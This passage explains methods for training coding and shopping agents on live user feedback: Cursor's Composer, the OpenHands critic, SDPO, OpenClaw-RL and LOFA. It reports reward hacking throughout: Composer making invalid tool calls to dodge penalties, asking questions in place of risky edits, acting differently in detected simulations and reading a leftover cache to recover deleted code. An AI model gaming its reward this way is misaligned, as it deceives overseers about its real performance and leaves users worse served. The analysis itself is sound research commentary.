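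The code programmers write can also show what the suggestion should have been. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a code-completion system at Tencent that records the text before and after the cursor and waits until the programmer has finished working there. It then takes the code between those two pieces of text as the correct answer, and another language model trims it to a sensible length for a suggestion. Training on these corrections raised the acceptance rate from 25.7% to 35.7%. Each correction provides more information than whether the programmer accepted the suggestion. But if a programmer accepts a suggestion with a bug and moves on without fixing it, the bug becomes part of the correct answer.

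### A new Composer every five hours

Cursor trains Composer mostly in simulation. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes running a method similar to GRPO on coding tasks in a copy of Cursor's own environment. Cursor left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can magnify trivial differences.

A programmer's computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the programmer isn't. The simulation can also give itself away. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast interview, that the model sometimes detects a fake environment and behaves differently there. In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a further stage of training that uses real sessions with real users. It runs as a cycle:

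1. Cursor serves the current version of the model, called a checkpoint, and collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with it.
2. Cursor's software converts the users' reactions into rewards.
3. The training program uses these rewards to update all of the model's weights.
4. Cursor tests the new checkpoint for regressions, meaning tasks it now does worse. The tests include CursorBench, a set of tasks from the company's own engineering work.
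5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and starts again.

The cycle takes about five hours, so users can get a new version of Composer four times a day. For the much smaller Tab model, deploying a checkpoint and collecting the next batch of data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

Cursor keeps the details of Composer's reward secret. Cassano says only that it uses signs that a user was "happy or sad" about something the model produced. Heule and Katz's *Continually improving our agent harness* describes two such signs, which Cursor uses to compare versions of its harness. One is the share of the agent's code still in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. The other is the user's next message, which a language model reads. A user who moves on to the next feature was probably satisfied, and one who pastes in an error report probably wasn't.

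Speed matters because it keeps the data on-policy. Suppose users complain that the agent's explanations are too long, and one update fixes this. If the next update uses sessions from before the fix, the same complaints will make the explanations shorter again, perhaps until they are useless. Jackson and colleagues cite this risk of overcorrection as one reason to train only on fresh data.

The rewards are also very noisy. In simulation, the model can attempt one task 16 or 128 times, but a real request gets only one attempt, so a complaint could mean that the attempt was bad, that the task was hard or that the user was in a bad mood. Only large batches can separate these causes. Suppose half of all episodes satisfy the user, and one of the agent's habits raises that share by one percentage point. Detecting the difference at two standard errors would take about 20,000 episodes with the habit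 and 20,000 without it. If the habit raised the share by only half a point, it would take about 80,000 of each.

Collecting this much feedback leaves many GPUs idle, according to Cassano, while a step of simulated training takes only 5 to 15 minutes. Real users also won't put up with a bad model long enough to train it. Cursor therefore uses simulation to teach Composer to reason and use tools, and live feedback to improve the model once it is good.

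### Small gains in a live test

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test in Auto, the setting that lets Cursor choose the model.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

All three changes are in the right direction, but Cursor reported the figures itself, without a sample size, baseline rates or confidence intervals. If the changes are relative and 10% of users had been sending dissatisfied follow-ups, the new rate would be about 9.7%. That is a modest gain for one user but could be worthwhile across a whole product.

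The rise in persistent edits could also come from the agent attempting fewer edits. Suppose the old agent made 100 edits and 80 persisted. If the new agent skips five of the riskiest, including two that would have persisted, 78 of its 95 edits persist. The rate rises from 80% to 82.1%, a relative gain of 2.6%, even though users get two fewer useful edits. Cursor's results would be more convincing if they included the share of requests on which each version made any edits, especially because Composer once learned to avoid risky edits.

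Composer's reward seems likely to depend on edits that persist and replies that show satisfaction. If so, the test also shares any bias in the training, as OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering ChatGPT did.

### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer has to write its tool calls in a format the harness can run. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

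This can happen without any plan to cheat. Suppose a satisfied user gives a reward of 1 and a dissatisfied one gives −1. On tasks where the agent succeeds 30% of the time, a normal attempt scores −0.4 on average, so training makes normal attempts less likely there. An attempt with a broken call never enters the batch, so nothing makes it less likely, and it gains some of the probability that normal attempts lose. Dropping an episode has the same direct effect on the weights as giving it an exactly average score, which is better than the score a failed attempt would otherwise get.

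Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples. Other developers could easily make the same mistake. For example, a shop might drop every episode in which its refund agent's order lookup crashed, and the agent might learn to crash the lookup when a customer is angry. Discarding data is much safer when the agent can't influence which data is discarded. Even a cautious rule, such as giving no score when a user says nothing, could reward an agent for leaving dissatisfied users with nothing to reply to.

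Composer learned to exploit the other loophole by asking a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Part of its reward depended on its edits, and it couldn't be penalised for code it didn't write. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward kept favouring questions however rarely the agent edited, and the editing rate would have dropped steeply if nobody had stepped in.

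Jackson and colleagues blame a quirk in the reward function but don't say what it was. One design that would have this effect compares each edit with the average edit and leaves questions out of the comparison, so a question is never penalized. If equal numbers of edits have success rates of 90%, 70% and 50%, the average is 70%. The 50% edits score below that, so the agent replaces them with questions. The average of the remaining edits is then 80%, so the agent replaces the 70% edits too. Each round of replacement raises the average that the remaining edits are compared with.

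Cursor noticed the falling editing rate through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise it. Its tests for Composer 2 check how the model handles ambiguous requests and that it doesn't start editing when the user has only asked a question. The simulated training also penalises poor tool use, such as creating a to-do list and leaving the items unfinished.

### Do real users expose cheating?

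Jackson and colleagues admit that live training gives a model more to exploit, because any flaw in how Cursor collects data or calculates rewards can become a loophole. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with than in simulation, where it just earns a higher score, because real users are trying to get something done and will object. Cursor can then use each attempted hack to find a flaw in its training. They also write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. That's true, but both loopholes existed because the reward didn't capture this.

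The argument works well for failures that users notice. Any user will notice an agent that answers every request with a question. Programmers also complain often. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from developers who had agreed to share them. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, and interrupted it in another 4.5%.

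A reward for edits that users keep misses flaws that they don't see. Users kept 65.0% of the agent's lines in vibe-coding sessions, where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, compared with 55.9% in sessions where they shared the writing. Yet an automated scanner found about 3.8 times as many new security vulnerabilities per committed line in the vibe-coded work as in code that people wrote themselves, and 3.2 times as many as in the shared work. The reward would therefore have favoured the less secure code.

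Baumann and colleagues caution that users may have kept more lines because the agent's code was better suited to the task or because they checked it less. The developers were also early adopters who mostly used Claude Code, not Cursor, and people may choose vibe coding for different kinds of project. The study shows that persistence and security can move in opposite directions, but it doesn't show that Composer writes insecure code.

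Research on Cursor's own users supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) compared open-source projects before and after they adopted the editor. New warnings from a program that checks code quality rose in 16 of 20 categories, and warnings about overly complex code rose from 7.59 to 22.92 per repository per month. Some of this increase may come from writing more code each month, and the study came out before Cursor announced real-time RL for Composer. But a programmer can accept overly complex code and not regret it until much later.

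An invented example shows how often users would need to notice security holes for their feedback to favour careful code. A careful approach to some task gives working code 80% of the time. A shortcut appears to work 95% of the time, but one in five of those programs has a security hole. If users notice 10% of the holes and reject the code when they do, they accept the shortcut's code 93% of the time. They would have to notice about four in five holes before they accepted the careful approach's code more often. Most of Composer's feedback arrives within an hour of an edit, and users find few security holes that quickly.

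Cursor's regression tests could catch some of the problems users miss, if the tests measure those problems and stay separate from the training data. That separation has already failed once. In July 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* disclosed that the training data for that model, which Cursor built with SpaceXAI, had accidentally included an earlier snapshot of Cursor's codebase. This gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench.

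### Hints for a long task

A single attempt by Composer can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, which makes it even harder to tell from one reward what went wrong. If Composer calls a tool that doesn't exist, it gets a "Tool not found" error and carries on. One error among hundreds of valid calls hardly affects the final reward, so training does little to discourage it.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes a remedy for such errors. Cursor inserts a short hint at the point of the error, such as a reminder of the available tools. With the hint in its context, the model gives a lower probability to the wrong tool and a higher one to a valid replacement. Cursor then trains the model, on that turn only, to bring its probabilities without the hint closer to those with it. This is a form of self-distillation. Cursor used the same method to improve coding style and communication.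 The method requires a person or program to find the mistake first.

Composer 2.5 also trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, and some of these had new loopholes. In one kind of task, Cursor deleted a feature from a codebase and rewarded the model for rebuilding it. The model once found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover the signature of a deleted function. Cursor discovered this with AI monitoring tools. Users might not have objected, since recovering lost code from a cache can be useful when somebody needs it back.

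Longer tasks will make live feedback scarcer. In eight hours, a programmer can judge 48 results if each task takes the agent ten minutes, but only one if the task takes all eight hours. Jackson and colleagues expect these rarer judgements to be clearer, because the user sees a finished result rather than an isolated edit. Each judgement would have to be many times more informative to make up for the smaller number.

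Long tasks also conflict with the five-hour cycle. By the time a user sees the result of an eight-hour task, Cursor could have replaced the checkpoint that started it. Cursor would then have to train on older data or update less often. Cassano's team has been trying to shorten the cycle, but he expects to lengthen it again as Composer takes on longer work.

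## OpenHands: a judge trained on scarce real-world outcomes

Cursor has enough users to retrain its agent on their reactions several times a day. OpenHands, a company that develops an open-source coding agent of the same name, instead trained a separate model, the critic, to score the agent's work. It mainly uses the scores to choose among attempts.

OpenHands trained its first critic using unit tests, small programs that check whether code works. Wang (2025) reported in *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* that using this critic to pick one of five attempts raised the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified from 60.6% to 66.4%. That benchmark consists of 500 real software problems with tests attached. Users' requests rarely come with tests, so OpenHands had to train its next critic on user feedback.

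### What users leave behind

Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, asked OpenHands users to rate the agent from one to five stars each time it finished a piece of work. Users rated 1,747 of more than 36,000 sessions, about 5%, and gave 4.07 stars on average. Users who gave ratings sent more messages than those who didn't. The correlation between ratings and whether the agent pushed its code to the shared repository was only 0.12, so stars and use of the code seem to measure fairly different things.

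OpenHands had these ratings but trained the new critic on what happened to the code. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, explain that stars may reflect surface impressions or accidental clicks, and users may discover a bug only after rating. They divided 38,241 conversations into 151,837 segments, each running from a user's request until the agent declares it has finished. They then looked for two outcomes.

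The first was whether somebody merged the pull request, a proposed set of changes to a project. This was known for 9,750 segments, or 6%. All segments that contribute to the same pull request get the same label, even if a later segment replaced everything written in an earlier one.

The second outcome, code survival, gives each segment its own score, which is the share of its committed lines that remain in the final merged changes. If the agent commits 100 lines and somebody rewrites 40 before the merge, survival is 0.6. Wang and colleagues scored only the segments they could trace a commit to, which came to 5,349 segments, or 4%.

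### Twenty-four features for every segment

To learn from the other 96%, Wang and colleagues defined 24 features that a reader can find in a session's record without knowing how the session turned out. Thirteen describe problems with the agent's behaviour, such as misunderstanding the request, skipping tests, or repeating a failed action three or more times. Nine describe the user's next message, including its sentiment and whether it corrects the agent or asks it to undo the work. The last two separate external failures, such as a network outage, from ones the agent caused.

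OpenAI's o3 model labelled the segments. It saw the user's next message if there was one, but never the outcome. Wang and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter critic model to predict both the features and the outcome from the segment alone. The critic therefore has to predict how the user will react when it predicts features about the user's next message.

In outline, the loss for one segment is

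sum of ℓ(feature) over the labelled features + m × ℓ(success),

where ℓ is the yes-or-no loss used earlier for single ratings, and m is 1 if the segment has an outcome label and 0 if it doesn't. In the version that worked best, success meant that every line survived. A segment with no outcome still changes the weights through its features.

This should help because the training set had only 4,266 survival labels, for segments averaging 38,000 tokens. A model can fit that few labels using accidental cues, such as one language model's habits of phrasing. Here the model first learns to recognise features such as skipped tests and unfinished work from about 150,000 segments. If success depended only on the 24 features, there would be almost 180 survival labels per feature, making the problem much easier.

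But the features predict success much better on benchmarks than in users' projects. On SWE-bench, o3 judging the code incomplete or the testing insufficient was associated, in each case, with a success rate 21 percentage points lower. In real sessions, the success rate was 1 point higher with incomplete code and 1 point lower with insufficient testing. The clearest warning sign in real sessions was a request to remove or revert the work, which was associated with a success rate 13 points lower.

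### Which outcome worked best

Wang and colleagues compared critics by AUROC, the chance that a critic ranks a random success above a random failure, and by how often the attempt a critic picked from eight solved a SWE-bench task. The last two columns cover early stopping, explained below.

| Critic's training | AUROC on users' outcomes | Best of 8 solves the task | Gain from early stopping | Attempts used |
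|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark data only | 0.48 (merge), 0.45 (survival) | 45.6% | +12.9 points | 5.12 |
| Merge | 0.64 | 57.1% | +13.7 points | 4.13 |
| Merge and features | 0.58 | 72.1% | +18.4 points | 1.44 |
| Survival | 0.65 | 63.6% | +19.1 points | 1.76 |
| Survival and features | 0.69 | 73.8% | +17.7 points | 1.35 |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 57.9% | 0 | 8 |

The critic trained only on benchmark data was slightly worse than chance at predicting what users would keep. The critic trained on survival with the features had the best AUROC, and Wang and colleagues conclude that survival is the better outcome to train on. But they tested each critic on the outcome it had learned to predict, so the higher score may only mean that survival is easier to predict than merging, which can depend on whether a reviewer has time. Without the features, the survival and merging critics scored almost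 the same.

For choosing attempts on SWE-bench, the features mattered far more than the choice of outcome. They added 15 points to the merge critic and 10 to the survival critic, leaving the two only two or three tasks apart. Every critic was also trained on 4,238 attempts at benchmark tasks with unit-test results, about as many as there were survival labels from users, so users' outcomes may have contributed little to the selection results. The comparison doesn't include a critic trained on only the features and unit tests, which would help settle this.

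### Why 15.9 points is about 4.7

The headline result covers only the "rerankable subset", the 148 tasks on which at least one of eight attempts succeeded and at least one failed. The critic's pick solved 73.8% of these tasks, 15.9 points more than a random pick. On the other 352 tasks, the attempts all succeeded or all failed, so the choice of attempt couldn't affect the result.

Testing only on these tasks is a reasonable way to measure the critic's judgement, but a user with a mixture of tasks would see a smaller benefit. Across all 500 tasks, the gain is 15.9 × 148/500, or about 4.7 points. Other results in the paper, which appear to cover the whole benchmark, show a similar gain, from 73.2% for a random pick to 77.8% for the critic's pick.

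The eight attempts also came from two models, four from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four from Claude Opus 4.5. When the critic chose among four attempts by the same model, it gained only 3.9 points with Sonnet (at most six tasks) and 2.6 with Opus (at most four). Choosing among four attempts from the mixed pool gained 14.8 points, so the number of attempts doesn't explain the difference.

Much of the 15.9-point gain may therefore come from recognising the stronger model's work. Suppose Opus solved 70% of the 148 tasks and Sonnet 46%. Always picking an Opus attempt would then beat a random pick across both models by 12 points, without judging any code. Wang and colleagues emphasise that the critic with features beat chance on both models, while the one trained on survival alone fell 8.1 points below chance on Opus. That is a real advantage, but a team that runs a single model should expect a much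 smaller gain.

### Stopping at the first good attempt

Best-of-N selection runs every attempt before choosing one. With early stopping, the agent makes one attempt at a time, up to a limit of eight, and the harness accepts the first that the critic scores above 0.5. This took 1.35 attempts on average, which is 83% fewer than eight. For a team that normally runs one attempt, it would mean about 35% more attempts.

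Early stopping needs a score that is meaningful on its own, while selection needs only a ranking. A Bradley-Terry reward would be a poor fit for early stopping because it has no natural zero. A critic that estimates the probability of success can be used with a fixed threshold, provided its estimates are reasonably accurate.

The reported gain of 17.7 points over random choice is harder to interpret and less convincing than the saving in attempts. The critic trained only on benchmark data did worse than chance when picking from eight attempts, yet early stopping with the same critic was still reported to gain 12.9 points. The paper doesn't explain this, and some of the gain may come from how the test was scored.

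### Choosing what to train on

Wang and colleagues also used the critic to choose training data. They fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter coding model on three sets of 3,673 segments and tested each resulting model on SWE-bench Verified. The original model solved 233 of the 500 tasks. It solved 231 after training on random segments, 239 after training on the segments the critic scored highest, and 252 after training on segments whose code had fully survived.

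The six extra tasks could easily be due to chance, since a score near 47% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The result for surviving code is stronger. If it holds up, a developer with a few thousand segments with real outcomes may do better to train on them directly than to have a critic select from a much larger set.

### What the critic inherits

A critic trained on people's decisions also learns their blind spots and the habits of their workplaces. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 353 rejected pull requests from coding agents and found a clear failure by the agent in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% were rejected for reasons such as duplicated work or inactivity, and the rest gave no visible reason. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study by Duma and colleagues of 1,210 merged bug fixes, which found that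 a merge is weak evidence of the code's quality afterwards.

Survival avoids some of this noise, but it is measured only up to the merge and, like the persistence of Composer's edits, misses flaws that nobody notices. In real sessions, success was 5 points more common when o3 had flagged a risky action taken without permission. One example of such an action given to o3 was pushing code straight to a project's main branch, which might help the code end up in the project. A critic trained on this outcome could learn to prefer such pushes.

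Following the code for longer would catch some code that users regret keeping only later, but the results depend heavily on the method. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, ran 22 analyses comparing code by the agent Devin with human code across projects. Fifteen found that Devin's code was changed sooner when they treated every line as independent, but only three did when they allowed for lines in the same project changing together.

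The features have a different source of bias, because o3 supplied the labels. The critic reproduced those labels with an average AUROC of 0.78, which measures agreement with o3 rather than with people. If o3 misses a certain kind of mistake, the critic will probably miss it too.

### Is selection safer than training?

A critic's errors can do less damage in selection than in training. The agent's weights stay the same, so it can't gradually learn habits that the critic overrates, and choosing one of eight attempts produces a KL divergence of only about 1.2. But with the critic trained on survival alone, the chosen attempt solved 68.7% of tasks when picked from four attempts and 63.6% when picked from eight, because more attempts gave the critic more chances to overrate a bad one. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall in best-of-N selection, and finds that a more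 pessimistic selection rule reduces the decline.

Wang and colleagues suggest that their critic could also serve as a reward for reinforcement learning, but they didn't test this. Its success at selection is only weak evidence that it would work. In *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025), two judges of coding attempts improved selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points. Training an agent with one judge's scores as the reward went smoothly, but training with the other's collapsed. Selection only requires a good attempt to score highest, while training uses the scores of all the attempts. The judge that failed had an AUROC 0.095 lower, and its scores were about three times as far from the true success rates.

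By that standard, the OpenHands critic looks risky as a reward. On users' sessions, it approved 87% of the segments whose code fully survived, but its precision implies that it also approved about two thirds of the others. The difference between these rates, Youden's index J, is about 0.2, so training would keep only a fifth of the signal even if the errors were random. More labels help but don't eliminate the errors. *SWE-Critix* (Hu and Chong, 2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter judge on about 119,000 attempts, nearly all labelled by unit tests alone, and the judge still approved 36% of failed attempts.

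Training could also teach the agent to game the features. An agent penalised for insufficient testing might write many tests that can't fail. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the same kind of problem when training models on medical and scientific questions. With a weak judge, the medical model's score on a separate test peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. A stronger judge reduced the exploitation but didn't eliminate it.

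OpenHands' *Critic (Experimental)* also describes an option between selection and training, in which the harness sends the critic's score and any detected problems back to the agent as a prompt to improve its work. The feature is off by default. When it is turned on, the default settings send this prompt if the predicted chance of success is below 60% or a specific problem has a probability above 75%, and the process repeats up to three times. The weights stay fixed, but the agent can now revise its work to improve the critic's assessment, whether or not the user benefits. *The Verification Stack* (Wang and Smith, 2026) gives detailed results from everyday use of OpenHands' separate code-review bot, but not of the critic.

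## Turning users' replies into weight updates

A critic's score measures how well an agent did but doesn't identify what it should change. Users often explain what to change in their next message, as the customer with the headphones did.

A user can point out a faulty step in a single sentence. A yes-or-no rating carries at most one bit of information, and finding one faulty step among 32 takes five bits. A developer who had only ratings would need at least five perfectly reliable ratings of well-chosen attempts, and in practice far more.

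In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) measured how much the extra detail helps. They took good answers to hard programming, mathematics and logic questions and had a model plant an error in each. In one example, the model removed the condition from a database command for deleting inactive accounts, so the command would have deleted every account. Two models then tried to repair the answers with different amounts of feedback.

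| Feedback | Repaired by Gemini 3 Flash | Repaired by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| A problem exists | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Being told only that something was wrong gave both models about a third of the benefit of a full correction. This feedback was unusually reliable because the model that planted the errors also wrote the feedback. The feedback also stayed in the context, whereas three methods from 2026 are meant to get the same benefit from users' replies and store it in the weights.

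### Scoring an answer in hindsight

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) relies on the model's own ability to understand a reply. Its method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), is a form of distillation, which usually trains one model to match the probabilities of a better one. In SDPO, the better model is the same model after it has read the user's reply.

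The model scores each token of its earlier answer twice. The first time, it sees only the conversation up to that answer. The second time, the prompt also contains the user's next message, with an instruction to use it as a guide. The difference is the token's advantage:

advantage = log π(token | context, reply) − log π(token | context),

where π is the model's probability and the context includes the answer's earlier tokens. Training makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative ones less likely. On average, this moves the model's ordinary probabilities towards its hindsight probabilities, which stay fixed during each update. Nobody has to write a corrected answer or train a reward model. Cursor's hints for Composer work on the same principle.

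In the paper's example, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to "Is water wet?" The model answers "YES, water is wet." and the user complains that they said YES or NO only. If, to use invented numbers, the complaint raises the probability of "YES" from 0.80 to 0.84 and lowers the probability of the comma after it from 0.60 to 0.03, the advantages are +0.05 and −3.0. Training therefore keeps the answer and discourages the model from adding to it. A thumbs-down would have penalised "YES" and the comma equally.

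Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, under idealised assumptions, SDPO raises the hidden reward that the user assigns to answers. One assumption is that the model treats a reply as evidence according to Bayes' rule. Taken literally, this could backfire, because people mostly complain that an answer is too long when it is long. A model that followed Bayes' rule would infer from the complaint that the answer had been long, and would make long answers more probable. SDPO's prompt avoids this by presenting the reply as guidance for an answer still to come. Since this departs from the proof's assumption, the case for the method rests on its experiments.

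### Training on 14,000 real conversations

The training data came from WildChat, a collection of conversations between the public and older OpenAI models. Kleine Buening and colleagues used WildFeedback, a subset of roughly 3% of those conversations, chosen for signs of feedback. After they dropped conversations without a follow-up message, 14,000 remained, with about 50,000 replies. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers, so the models being trained learned from reactions to other models' mistakes.

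The table shows scores before and after training. AlpacaEval uses a language model to compare answers with reference answers, and IFEval checks whether a model follows precise instructions. The Arena-Hard column covers difficult mathematics and coding prompts, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge.

| | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Arena-Hard | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
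| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B (SFT) | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B (DPO) | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, unfiltered data | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

Qwen3-8B improved on every test, but most of the gains were small. The 1.1-point rise on IFEval amounts to about six of its 541 prompts. Qwen3-4B gained much more on AlpacaEval but lost about an eighth of its Arena-Hard score. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that SDPO works best when the model can already interpret replies reliably, though the smallest model's 8.2-point gain doesn't fully fit this explanation. Qwen3-8B kept only about half of its gains on AlpacaEval and IFEval, and got slightly worse at Arena-Hard, when it was trained on a random sample of WildChat instead of the filtered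 set.

The improvement didn't come from imitating the logged answers, since fine-tuning Qwen3-4B directly on them lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. It is less clear how much the content of each reply mattered, because the researchers didn't test pairing answers with replies from unrelated conversations. In *How Much Does the Hint Matter?* (2026), self-distillation with a specific critique of each mistake raised accuracy on financial problems from 69.2% to 72.2%, but replacing every critique with "Your mistake is conceptual" worked about as well.

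The content clearly did matter in the personalisation tests. Qwen3-4B wrote summaries for a simulated user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly text. A judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 replies, and more than 95% of the time after 200. When the user's tastes reversed after 250 replies, the model soon reversed its style too. In another test, a Qwen3-8B model learned three compatible preferences one after another, including a dislike of filler praise, without forgetting the earlier ones.

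However, language models played all these users and judged the results. The simulated users were told to comment only on the chosen preferences, and the judges were told to ignore factual accuracy. These results show that SDPO can learn a style quickly when every reply is about style. Real users change the subject, and SDPO seems to handle that reasonably well. In the researchers' examples, when a user followed a request for an email with "What is 27*4?", the advantages were close to zero.

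### OpenClaw-RL: a score and a hint

SDPO shows the model every reply as the user wrote it. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a judge that interprets the reply first. (These are not the Wang and Chen behind the OpenHands critic.) The system trains the model behind OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, while people use it.

After each action, the judge reads what happened next, such as a user's reply or a tool's output, and labels the action good (+1), bad (−1) or neutral (0). If the reply contains a useful correction, the judge also writes a hint of one to three sentences. The model then recomputes the probability of each token in its earlier answer with the hint in the prompt. A single loss function combines the judge's label, which applies to the whole answer, with the token-by-token signal from the hint.

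The judge's rules are crude. Any request for a change counts as negative, so a refund agent would lose reward if a customer asked to switch the refund to a different card. A tool call that returns without an error counts as positive, even if it issued a refund the shop didn't owe. *HINT-SD* (2026) adds that a judge that sees only the next event can miss mistakes that cause problems several turns later.

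Poor hints can also make training unstable, because they may push the model towards words it would almost never use. Wang and colleagues therefore generate three hints and choose the one that changes the model's most likely tokens least. They also cap the size of each difference in log probability at 1, so the −3.0 in the water example would become −1. With a 32-billion-parameter model, learning a user's preferences took an average of 12.5 sessions with hints chosen this way and 16.1 with hints chosen at random. Training on the score alone took 15.8, so the random hints didn't help.

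The system uses separate processes for serving the model, hosting the environments, judging the results and training. Users don't have to wait for judging or training, and the serving process receives updated weights at set points. The personal-assistant experiments ran on eight GPUs and updated the model after every 16 samples.

Those experiments had three simulated users working on school mathematics problems. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted warm comments. The table shows how many sessions the model needed before its first response satisfied the user three times in a row, averaged over the users and five trials. Mem0 and Cognee store what they learn outside the model.

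| Method | One model for all three users | A separate model for each |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Although hints contain more information than scores, using hints alone was the slowest method, partly because only some replies contain a correction. The combined method was faster than storing notes only when the three users shared a model instead of each having a separate one. Wang and colleagues think this is because the users' goals were related, but a shared model also gets training data three times as fast.

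The tests for success were superficial: no bold text or numbered lists for the student, at least 100 tokens for the teaching assistant, and phrases such as "well done" for the teacher. In one example, a comment that had only given the correct answer, 189 hours, became several paragraphs of praise, including "Brilliant work!" The model had learned what this teacher wanted, but the experiment didn't measure whether the comments had become more useful to students.

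Wang and colleagues also tried the judge's scores on longer tasks. Adding them to a reward for the final outcome raised the success rate from 0.19 to 0.25 for an agent that solves mathematics problems with tools, and from 0.31 to 0.33 for one that operates a computer's graphical interface. They tested the second agent on the same tasks they had trained it on.

### LOFA: purchases and instructions

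A shopping agent gets feedback from what people buy as well as what they say. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents LOFA, a method that uses both, and tests it on logs from the Chinese retailer JD.com.

LOFA first trains the agent with GRPO on about 6,300 sessions that ended in a purchase. The agent ranks products, and its reward depends on the position of the product the customer bought: 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, and so on down to 0.29 for tenth. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

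The second stage uses about 7,400 turns from conversations, whether or not they led to a purchase. A language model classifies the user's next message, discards changes of topic, and explains what was wrong with the agent's answer. The agent then writes a new answer. A copy of the agent, given the old answer, the user's reply and the explanation, scores the new answer token by token. LOFA trains the agent on its own current answers, whereas SDPO's main experiment scored answers from old logs.

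| Training | Purchased item ranked first | User's objection resolved |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-8B) | 26.8% | 54.4% |
| Purchases only | 41.1% | 56.8% |
| Replies only | 27.8% | 60.1% |
| Purchases, then replies | 42.1% | 60.2% |
| Replies, then purchases | 42.0% | 59.2% |

The agent learned what to recommend mainly from purchases and how to respond from replies. The order of the two stages made little difference. The full method resolved 47 more of the 812 test objections than the untrained model, and 38 of these were in the implicit deduction category, in which the user adds a requirement that the agent could have inferred. This category makes up about two thirds of the data and is vulnerable to hindsight bias, because a labelling model that has been told the shopper wanted blue can easily generate reasons why the agent should have inferred it.

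Zhang and colleagues tested LOFA only offline, and DeepSeek-V3.2 both labelled the training feedback and judged the final answers. One of their examples shows why this matters. A shopper wanted only outfits that could arrive the same day, but the original agent listed sets that would arrive the next day, including one from NASA MARVEL and one from PLAYBOY. The trained agent recommended sets from the same two brands, mentioned 30-minute express delivery, and got credit for resolving the objection. The example is abridged and the products may differ, but if they were the same, the agent had learned to promise the delivery time the shopper wanted.

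### How noisy are users' replies?

Liu and colleagues had reached a more pessimistic conclusion in 2025. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers for conversations in which users were dissatisfied, using either the original request alone or both the request and the user's complaint. They then fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on 20,000 answers of each kind from each of two chat logs.

Models trained on the answers written with the complaint scored higher in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions. They scored lower in all four on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests. In the worst case, the score was 31.8 instead of 51.7. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to infer unspoken wishes may make a model worse at following clear instructions.

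Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the evaluation instead. With feedback from real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash resolved 89% of complaints, up from 70% without it. But when only the answer written with the feedback resolved the complaint, an automated judge preferred that answer 34% of the time. They found that judges favour changes in style over corrections of substance.

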